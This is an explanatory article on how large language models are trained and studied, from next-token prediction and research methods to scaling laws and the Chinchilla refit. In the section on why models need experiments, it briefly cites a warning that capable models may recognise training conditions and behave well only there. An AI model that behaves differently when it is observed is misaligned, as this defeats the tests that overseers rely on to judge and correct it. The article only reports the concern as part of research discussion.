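# The Science of Language Models: Scaling, Emergent Abilities and Failure Modes

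## What a language model is and how it is studied

A language model is a computer program that takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". Large language models are very large neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, and they form the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers know exactly how they trained a model, but they mostly learn what it can do and where it fails by testing it afterwards.

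### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before training, developers fix a vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of tokens, and a program called a tokenizer splits any text into tokens from that vocabulary. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, runs the lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Most models use some version of the transformer, a 2017 network design in which an operation called attention lets the calculation at one position use information from earlier positions. To produce text, software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input, and runs the network again.

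The network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that control what it computes. The number of parameters, written N, is the model's size. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. The parameters start random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the software feeds the network a batch of text, compares its probabilities with the actual next tokens, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. One update is θ → θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters together, L is the error on the batch, and η is a small step size. Pretraining repeats this update over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

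Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. AI21 Labs, a model developer, reported a figure of 6 × 10²³ in 2024, but a year later it no longer disclosed one, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). "Scale" covers model size, amount of training data and training compute.

The error L, or loss, is computed from the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on that token is −ln p, and the model's loss is the average of this quantity over text it has not seen. A model that gives the right token probability 1/4 has a loss of ln 4 = 1.39 on it. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which here is 4, the same uncertainty as an even choice among four options. If the model gives the following token probability 1/2, its loss on that token is ln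 2 = 0.69, the average over the two tokens is 1.04, and the perplexity is 2.83. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, and one that gave every correct token probability 1 would have a loss of 0. Some papers report log-perplexity, which is the same number as the loss. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the regular decrease in loss with scale.

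### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Bowman (2023) explains in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that a base model given an instruction will tend to continue it instead of following it. A user can still get the model to do a task by prompting it in the original sense of the word, which means writing a text whose natural continuation is the answer, such as "The translation of 'cat' in French is".

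Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. Developers usually begin by training the model further on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, the outputs are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people, from a second model that predicts people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

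Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This began as a prompting technique. Adding "think step by step" to a question led some models to solve whole categories of mathematics problems that they otherwise got wrong. OpenAI's o1 made long chains of thought a standard feature in 2024. The written reasoning may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what actually produced the answer.

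Downstream tasks are the tasks people care about more than predicting the next token, such as arithmetic, coding or answering medical questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of these tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score depends on both the model and elicitation, which means the prompting, tools or extra training that testers use to bring out what the model can do.

### Why an engineered system needs experiments

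The designers of a language model choose its architecture, data, objective and update rule, but not its behaviour. Bowman compares a laboratory that pays for a larger model to someone "buying a mystery box", and gives the GPT series as an example. The original GPT could label short texts but could not usually write coherent ones, while GPT-3 was useful across a wide range of language tasks. Their designs hardly differ, but GPT-3 used roughly 20,000 times as much training compute, as well as more data and parameters. Its ability to learn a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt seems to have been discovered only after training. Its ability to do chain-of-thought reasoning was discovered several months after OpenAI had opened the model to the public.

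*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) treats language models as complex systems, like oceans and brains. Such a system has many simple parts with known rules, but its large-scale behaviour is hard to predict from those rules. The paper's running example is copying, which a program needs in order to summarise an article because it has to repeat names it has never seen before. In 2017 engineers built a dedicated copying mechanism into an older kind of network. The transformer's designers wanted faster training on parallel hardware, and the ability to copy from the input appeared as a side effect. Conversely, researchers have built several architectures to exploit long inputs and then found that the trained models made little use of them. No one planned for GPT-2 to summarise an article when "TL;DR" was added after it. People noticed this by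 reading outputs, and Holtzman and colleagues doubt that any benchmark could have revealed it, because a benchmark tests for what its designers already expect.

They call such behaviour "emergent", meaning only that it is hard to predict from the parts. The word also has a narrower and much more disputed use, for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. How hard behaviour is to predict also depends on what people know at the time. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a mathematical theory of training is already taking shape. They point out that an experimenter can record every weight and every update, so the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information. But they concede that practitioners still rely on methods found largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily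 work. The two groups of researchers therefore mostly agree about the present but differ on how long this situation will last.

A network is much more convenient to study than a brain. Holtzman and colleagues point out that an experimenter can save its complete state, knows exactly how one state leads to the next, can repeat a run exactly, and can alter a few weights while keeping the original intact. They add that there are no observer effects, because the same input has the same effect whatever the experimenter hopes to see. This last advantage covers only identical inputs, and a test rarely looks identical to ordinary use. Bowman warned in the same year that more capable models are better at recognising the circumstances under which they are trained, and so may learn to behave well in those circumstances and differently elsewhere.

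Raffel's blog post *A New Alchemy* (2023) described "language model development" as a subfield splitting off from deep learning, with its own assumptions: the architecture and training objective are basically settled, one model should do nearly any task without further training, the cost of running it hardly matters, and more compute gives better results. The title refers to a 2017 speech in which Ali Rahimi likened deep learning to alchemy, a craft that finds effective recipes without rigour. Raffel says he cringes at papers that study a model as if it were a black box. Holtzman and colleagues want more such papers. They argue that methods tied to one architecture's internals become useless when the architecture changes, as happened to the tools for analysing recurrent networks when transformers replaced those networks. Events since 2023 somewhat support their argument, because the architecture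 was less settled than it looked. Three quarters of the layers in Kimi K3 are recurrent.

Bowman called the science of these models "especially immature", and some of the reasons are institutional. The models came out of natural language processing, a field that developed its tools to measure how well computers use language, but many pressing questions about the models are not about language use. Many of the most cited papers never went through peer review. Companies also keep the details of training secret, and they have become more secretive since Bowman wrote.

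### The kinds of evidence

In a controlled training run, researchers train models that differ in one respect and compare the results. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) took saved copies of four models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with the last 7% of training still to go. They then reran that part on the same text in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. On WinoBias, a benchmark that pairs pronouns with occupations, stereotyped answers became less frequent at every size, and in the largest of the four the bias reversed. The strength of this design is that researchers can attribute the effect to the pronouns, since nothing else changed. However, few groups can afford to train a large model twice, and an effect found in a small model may not carry over to a large one.

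Theorists simplify further by replacing the real network with a toy model they can solve completely with mathematics, much as physicists began with the hydrogen atom. This work can explain why a pattern must arise and predict its exact form. But the simplification may have removed whatever matters most in a real model.

Researchers run many released models of different sizes and dates on the same tasks and look for trends. Because the models are already trained, this is the cheapest way to study the largest ones. But the models differ in data, architecture and post-training all at once, so researchers can seldom tell what caused a trend.

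In behavioural tests, such as benchmarks, researchers give a model questions and score its answers. These tests work on any system that accepts text, and they can measure performance on the tasks users care about. But an answer does not show how the model reached it. Bowman points out that a single success may come from memory, especially if the test questions or their answers were in the training data (contamination), and that a single failure may disappear when the tester rewords the question.

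Researchers can look for the mechanism inside the network by reading or altering the numbers that pass between layers. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows the network's last step, which turns internal numbers into token probabilities, through 32 saved stages of a one-billion-parameter model's training. It also examines a smaller model, a larger one and one with a different architecture. Such work can test explanations that outputs alone can't settle, but it can also mislead because a method usually captures only part of the computation. Bowman notes that several techniques that first seemed to offer insight later proved badly wrong.

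Finally, researchers study deployment records, such as conversation logs and incident reports, and run trials in which volunteers use a model under controlled conditions. Only these methods show what happens when people use real products. But logs have no comparison group, and the companies hold most of them, while trials tend to be short and cover few tasks.

### Research suites and closed products

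Which of these methods researchers can use depends on their access to the model. The non-profit group EleutherAI built the Pythia models for research, not to set performance records. They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each size has two versions, one trained on text with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, all models were trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens in total. For each model, EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

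Because the order of the training text is known, researchers can test whether a passage's position affects how likely a model is to memorise it. Some of the Pythia researchers had expected models to memorise text from late in training more than text from early on. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32, and found such passages spread evenly through training. Later additions to the suite include nine further runs from different random starting points. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) points out that these runs let researchers check whether a result holds when the starting point changes. That study used the 14-million-parameter model, another later addition, as a "model organism".

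Pythia includes only base models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) extends the same openness to post-training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the data, code and checkpoints from every stage for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, including versions that write a chain of thought. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss release on similar terms, for models that also handle inputs other than text.

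Most "open" models offer less than this. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, often without the training data. According to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), that is enough to use and adapt a model, while a fully open release adds the data and code behind it. Research projects sometimes fall short of full openness too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides recipes and results for 48 runs of one type of network, but the project had clearance to release only the weights of its 16 transformers. Anyone who wants to examine the other models must train them again.

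The best-known commercial models are closed, so outsiders can only send text in and get text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes what this prevents.

- Outsiders cannot hold the model still. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in June 2023 differed from their scores in March by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of the GPT-3.5 versions involved, so nobody can repeat the full comparison.
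- They cannot separate the language model from the product around it, which may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools. A good or bad answer may be the work of any of these.
- They generally cannot see the full set of probabilities, and never the internal states. Take a camper who forgot her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To find out whether a model captures the physics, a researcher would compare the probability of "leaves" with that of "water", and a closed product returns only the word it picked.

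Researchers can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to research. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* mentions a US export-control order that forced Anthropic to take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline.

Meanwhile, companies are telling outsiders less about their models. Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the drop, but most developers scored in both years also scored lower in 2025. Developers disclosed the least about training data and training compute, which any study of scale needs to know. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

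Michaelov and colleagues still see good uses for closed models. If a closed model produces a mathematical proof that anyone can check, the proof remains valid whatever later happens to the model. Closed models are also the right ones to study for questions about effects on people, because they are the models the public uses. For most other purposes, the best-controlled evidence comes from comparatively small models. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and the largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion, while the biggest open-weight models now have trillions. Anyone who applies this evidence to a frontier system needs a separate argument that the result carries over.

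## How prediction error falls with size, data and compute

Researchers usually justify applying results from small models to large ones on the grounds that loss falls smoothly as scale grows. They can measure loss on models that take little compute to train, fit a curve, and predict the loss of a model that would take far more. Some of these predictions have been accurate, but the curves are easy to get wrong. From 2020 to 2022, the most influential curve encouraged developers to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

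### How researchers run a scaling study

In a scaling study, researchers train a set of models that differ in one factor, such as size. They record each model's final loss, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to a scale they have not tried. Then they train a model at that scale to check the prediction.

*Neurograf v1* (2026) has a simple example of the fitting step. Its developers trained five Romanian language models, from 160 million to 6 billion parameters, on the same 131 billion tokens. The losses follow the curve

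BPB = 0.4366 + 0.2602 / N^0.3047

where N is in billions of parameters. BPB (bits per byte) is the loss in other units, which allow comparisons between models with different tokenizers. The second term is a power law: multiplying N by ten always divides it by the same number, here about two. By this formula the 6-billion model has a BPB of 0.59, and a model ten times larger would reach 0.51. A pure power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the main use of such laws as deciding how to divide compute between model size and data.

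The curve approaches the constant 0.4366 as N grows. *Neurograf v1* warns against treating this constant as the entropy of Romanian, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. All five models were trained on the same limited amount of text, so the constant also includes any error caused by that limit.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a ladder of progressively larger models. The final one, Beam Base, matched the performance its developers had predicted from a trend across four orders of magnitude in compute. Separate fitted formulas set the learning rate (the step size η) and the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) for each model, so these settings changed along the ladder. A scaling law of this kind describes the whole training recipe, including the rules for changing the settings as models grow.

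### The 2020 laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found a power law for each factor when the other two were not holding the model back:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for a model with N parameters and plenty of text.
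- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for a large model with D tokens of text, if training stops before the model starts to overfit.
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 for compute C, divided in the best way between size and training. The unit here is the petaflop-day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Halving the loss through compute would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The constants inside the brackets depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. The formulas don't include a minimum loss, so they would eventually predict a loss near zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew the trend had to flatten before then, but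 they saw no sign of it in the range they tested.

They recommended using most of any additional compute to make the model larger, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this seems to contradict the exponents, because loss falls faster with data than with size. The explanation is in their formula for loss during training, which is the sum of two terms. One falls with model size to the power 0.076, and the other falls with the number of updates to the power of about 0.76. Doubling the updates removes 41% of the update term, while doubling the size removes only 5% of the size term. The update term therefore becomes unimportant fairly early in a run, and after that, additional compute reduces loss more when used for a larger model than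 for more training.

Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were far too large for their compute. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data.

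In the training-curve method, they trained each size of model four times, for different lengths of time. For any amount of compute, they could then find the run with the lowest loss at that point and note its model size and the number of tokens it had used. The best model size, N, grew in proportion to C^0.50, where C is compute.

In its fixed-budget method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. On the same budget, a small model trains on more text than a large one. At each budget, the final loss falls and then rises as model size increases, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest train on too little text. The lowest point of a parabola fitted to each budget's results gave the best model size, which grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

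Finally they fitted one formula to all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, which in principle is the entropy of the text itself. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. With this method, the best N for a compute budget C grew as C^0.46. All three results mean that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate.

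Comparing two models with this formula also requires their compute, which is roughly C = 6ND. For each token, a pass through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on over four times as much text.

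| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited text (B/D^β) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from training on too little text. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03, but its extra training text lowers it by 0.09.

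The same formula gives the best division of compute between parameters and tokens. At the optimum, adding 1% more parameters and training on 1% fewer tokens should leave prediction error unchanged. This happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. For Gopher the two sides are 0.018 and 0.070, so another 1% of text would have reduced prediction error about four times as much as another 1% of parameters.

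Chinchilla beat Gopher, with lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts, and a score of 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. However, the comparison is not a clean test of the formula, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter updates), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale. They ran a better-controlled test with 10²¹ operations, about 1/500 of the compute used for each large model. A model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size they recommended, reached a lower loss than one with 4.7 billion, close to the best size under the 2020 laws.

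### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. The loss measured partway through such a run is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point, because the learning rate is still high. Short runs therefore looked worse than they were. With little compute, it seemed best to train a very small model for longer, so the estimate of the ideal amount of text started too high and then grew too slowly with compute.

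Estimates of the best model size for a given amount of compute also depend on how researchers count parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because this gave cleaner curves. Leaving out the table hardly changes the count for a large model, but some of their models were tiny. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a network with 2 layers and 128 numbers per token has 6.4 million parameters in the table and only 0.4 million elsewhere. A network with 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per token has 80 million in the table and 1.5 billion elsewhere. From the smaller network to the larger, the parameter count grows about 3,750-fold without the table but only about 230-fold with it. Leaving out the table therefore makes the best model size seem to grow much faster with compute than it does.

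Pearce and Song (2024) simulated the Chinchilla study with small models and without counting embeddings, and got exponents close to Kaplan's. Porian and colleagues (2024) investigated the disagreement with new experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises the causes they found, which included how parameters were counted, how long the learning rate took to rise at the start of a run, and a failure to tune the settings separately for each model size. Porian and colleagues also found that the Chinchilla result did not require careful lowering of the learning rate. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore seem to have been right about how to divide compute, but only partly right about why the earlier study reached a different answer.

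Small models may also have distorted the estimate of the best model size in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models". The paper fitted separate lines to its small, middle and large runs and got different slopes, with the larger runs pointing to smaller models. Its scaling law leaves out this curvature, and the paper warns that the law might still overestimate the best size for very large compute budgets.

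### Refitting the Chinchilla data

The three Chinchilla methods agreed less well than they first appeared to. Chinchilla itself trained on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the training-curve and fixed-budget methods. The fitted formula implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to find out why. They did not have the original data, so they extracted it from a graph in the paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the colour. This gave them 240 usable runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. Their own fit was

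L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

This formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which resolves the conflict between the methods. It also puts Chinchilla almost exactly at the optimum, because both sides of the balance condition are about 0.028. With the original constants they were 0.028 and 0.046, which implied that Chinchilla should have been even smaller.

The mistake came from the fitting procedure. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the program searching for the best constants stop too early. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The same fault made the reported ranges far too narrow. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. Separately,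 the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone raises the data term by 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens.

These corrections are small within the range of the experiments but large outside it. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the unrounded original formula and the refit both give a loss of 2.53. For 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the original gives 1.79 and the refit gives 1.88. That difference is larger than the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The original formula's 1.79 is also below the refit's floor of 1.82, so according to the refit no model of any size could reach it.

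Other researchers had meanwhile used the faulty constants, and Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, a web summary of the replication, lists several cases. Sardana and colleagues used the constants to work out how large a model should be when the developer also has to pay for running it. A developer who expects heavy use will want a smaller model with more training than the compute-optimal one, because smaller models cost less to run. Faiz and colleagues used the constants to weigh loss against carbon emissions, and Corrêa and colleagues used them to choose the size of a small open model.

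Fixed-budget fits also have a weakness, because the parabola only approximates the loss curve near its minimum. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* points out that researchers widely adopted the method without studying in detail how it behaves when the loss responds unequally to parameters and tokens. Weng also discusses the difficulty of fitting real data, using a toy simulation.

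The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the training text, so it is not always 20. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget experiment on two other collections of text and found that the best N grew as C^0.50 on web pages and C^0.53 on computer code. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues (2024), who found that higher-quality text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

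### When the text runs out

Increasing model size and training text at the same rate soon requires an enormous amount of text. By the training-curve method, a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion tokens. Developers who run short can train on the same text more than once. The Chinchilla formula does not cover this case, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that used less than one epoch (a full pass through the data).

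Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) extended the formula to repeated text. They found that training for up to about four epochs on the same text worked nearly as well as training on the same amount of new text. Each further pass helped less, until extra compute brought no benefit. A developer without enough new text eventually does better to spend the compute on more parameters.

Too many passes through the training text can also raise a model's loss on new text, because the model starts to fit the peculiarities of the text it was trained on. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) estimates that the ideal number of passes falls by a factor of 1.4 for every tenfold increase in data, and by a factor of 2.1 for every tenfold increase in model size with the same data.

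Making the model larger on a fixed supply of text also brings little. In the same study, the part of the loss above the floor falls with model size to the power 0.024, so ten times the parameters remove only about 5% of it. Combining separately trained models worked better. Four models together had a loss about 0.15 lower than a single model with the same total number of parameters. Loss fell no faster with size for combined models, whose exponents were 0.021 to 0.022, so the advantage is more like a one-time reduction. The fits for combined models rest on only six configurations.

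### Whether small experiments carry over

Researchers who use small runs to plan a large one must assume that the same pattern holds at both scales. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which Li and colleagues found many published scaling laws hard to reproduce and judged those from models with 100 million parameters or fewer to be unreliable. Lourie and colleagues think poor tuning is mostly to blame. Before each run, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size. If they choose badly for some models, those models' losses are too high and the curve fitted to them is wrong.

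They tested this by fitting laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checking the predictions on models of up to 268 million. At each scale they tried different numbers of hyperparameter combinations and kept the best.

- With 4 combinations, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit.
- With 64, a law appeared but predicted larger models poorly.
- With 256, it predicted them accurately.

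Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random hyperparameter combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This helps explain why scaling laws fitted to small models have a bad reputation, since few researchers try hundreds of combinations on a model they regard as a toy. The search is practical, however, because the smallest models train in under an hour on a single GPU.

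In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, the way parameters were counted made little difference to how well a law predicted loss. This need not conflict with the explanation of the Kaplan result, because two formulas can predict loss about equally well and still imply different divisions of compute, as the original Chinchilla fit and its correction did.

They then applied the method to the old question of whether the layers that keep a network's internal numbers in a stable range should come before or after each main block. The field took years to settle on putting them before. That placement also did better in the small experiments, and its advantage grew with size. Lourie and colleagues are more careful about numerical forecasts, because small errors in a fit compound as the curve extends. Their evidence is stronger for using small models to compare designs than for using them to predict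 the exact loss of a large one. The largest model they tested had 268 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest open-weight models.

*Predictable Scale (Part II)* proposes Farseer, a more flexible formula than Chinchilla's that fits the data and extrapolates better. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) adds the training settings to the inputs. Its prediction errors were 20–40% lower than the Chinchilla formula's, including on runs with up to ten times the compute of any run used for fitting. This suggests that much of the apparent noise around a scaling law comes from training settings the law leaves out.

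### Predicting the whole training curve

The laws described so far predict only the loss at the end of a training run. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that loss also follows a regular pattern during training. After a simple rescaling, the loss curves of models of different sizes fall onto a single curve.

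*Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) gives a version of the rescaling. Let x be the fraction of training completed, and E the loss floor. The rescaled loss is

F(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

which always ends at 1. Suppose the floor is 1.8, and a small model has a loss of 2.7 halfway through training and 2.4 at the end. Then F(0.5) is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If a larger model in the same family should finish at 2.1, its loss halfway through should be 1.8 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 2.25. A developer who sees 2.35 instead has an early sign that something is wrong.

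The curves coincide only when the models train on the same number of tokens per parameter and their learning rate and weight decay change correctly with scale. Qiu and colleagues found that the match breaks down when researchers scale the hyperparameters badly, which makes it a useful check on a training recipe. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the curves still coincide in practical training, where width, depth, learning rate, batch size and weight decay all change together.

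Related work starts from convex optimisation, the mathematics of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Formulas from this theory describe neural network training surprisingly well, even though a network's loss surface is not bowl-shaped. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, used these formulas to extrapolate losses and learning rates to runs up to 80 times longer and models up to 70 times larger.

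Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, combine this theory with the older end-of-run laws and an improved version of the rescaling. Their framework describes the loss, the overall size of the parameters and evaluation scores at any point in training and at any scale, both for language models and for models that also handle other kinds of data. They confirmed it across different architectures, optimizers, hyperparameters and amounts of compute, a much wider range of conditions than either Kaplan's or Hoffmann's law was fitted to.

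### Lower loss and better performance

Training runs show that loss falls predictably with more parameters and compute if developers keep to one recipe and one source of text, tune the settings well, and measure loss on that kind of text. This is narrower than the claim that more parameters and compute simply make a model better. The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) objects to the common view that scaling laws are obvious in that sense. The pattern extends somewhat beyond the training text. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books and Wikipedia, where loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell at about the same rate.

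Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. But developers can't use this result alone to predict what those capabilities will be at a loss that no model has yet reached.

Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and the same in two. It scored lower in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios, and no one could have predicted those four subjects from the formula for L.

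## Why the error follows a power law

Scaling laws are fitted curves, and they do not explain why loss follows a power law. Under a power law, each doubling of the training text removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss. If loss fell exponentially, each additional billion tokens would remove the same fraction. Some researchers trace the power law to the text, which contains a few very common patterns and many rare ones. Others trace it to the network, which must store many features in a limited number of dimensions. The answer bears on whether developers could make loss fall faster by changing the text or by changing the network.

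### Learning patterns from common to rare

Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) has the simplest version of the first explanation. Each example contains one feature, and the learner handles it correctly if that feature occurred at least once in training. If feature k has probability f_k, the expected error after D examples is the sum of f_k(1 − f_k)^D over all features. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that this error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−D/K), when there are K equally common features. When the frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, the error follows a power law too. Hutter tested this on the first 20,469 words of a book, and a power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well.

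Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea to model size and to real language models. They propose that knowledge comes in discrete units called quanta. Each is a fact or skill that a model either has or lacks, and models learn the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose the k-th most common quantum helps to predict a share p_k of all tokens, where

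p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ

and ζ is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. On those tokens the loss is b before the model learns the quantum and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has the loss

L = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L ≈ a + (b − a)/(αζ) × n^−α

which is a power law with floor a. If α is 1, for example, a model with the 10 most common quanta still lacks the one it needs on 5.8% of tokens, and a model with the 100 most common lacks it on 0.6%.

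If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and loss falls as N^(-α). For data, suppose a model needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. The rarest quantum it can learn from D examples has D × p_n = τ, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and loss falls as D^(-α/(α+1)). In the example with α = 1, the 100th quantum is 100 times rarer than the 10th, so learning ten times as many quanta takes 100 times as much text.

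The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than the size exponent, but it is larger in both the 2020 laws and the corrected Chinchilla fit. Given the Chinchilla size exponent of 0.348, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366. One likely reason is that the model treats parameters and data as separate limits on learning, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In practice, larger networks also learn more from each example.

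They first tested the model on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles. Each input identified a puzzle and gave 100 bits, and the network had to work out whether the number of ones among three bits specific to that puzzle was even or odd. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly at some size or amount of data, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data have the right structure.

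The results on real text were less clear. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta, but concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as continuous. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how each would change the parameters of the smallest Pythia model, and used the groups as rough stand-ins for quanta. Group size fell as a power of rank, with a measured exponent of 1.24, uncertain by at least 0.2, and an expected exponent of 1.08. The expected value came from a size exponent of 0.083, which they had fitted without a floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that including a floor nearly doubles that size exponent. That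 would raise the expected value to roughly 1.15, closer to the measurement, but the measurement is too imprecise for the closer match to be strong evidence.

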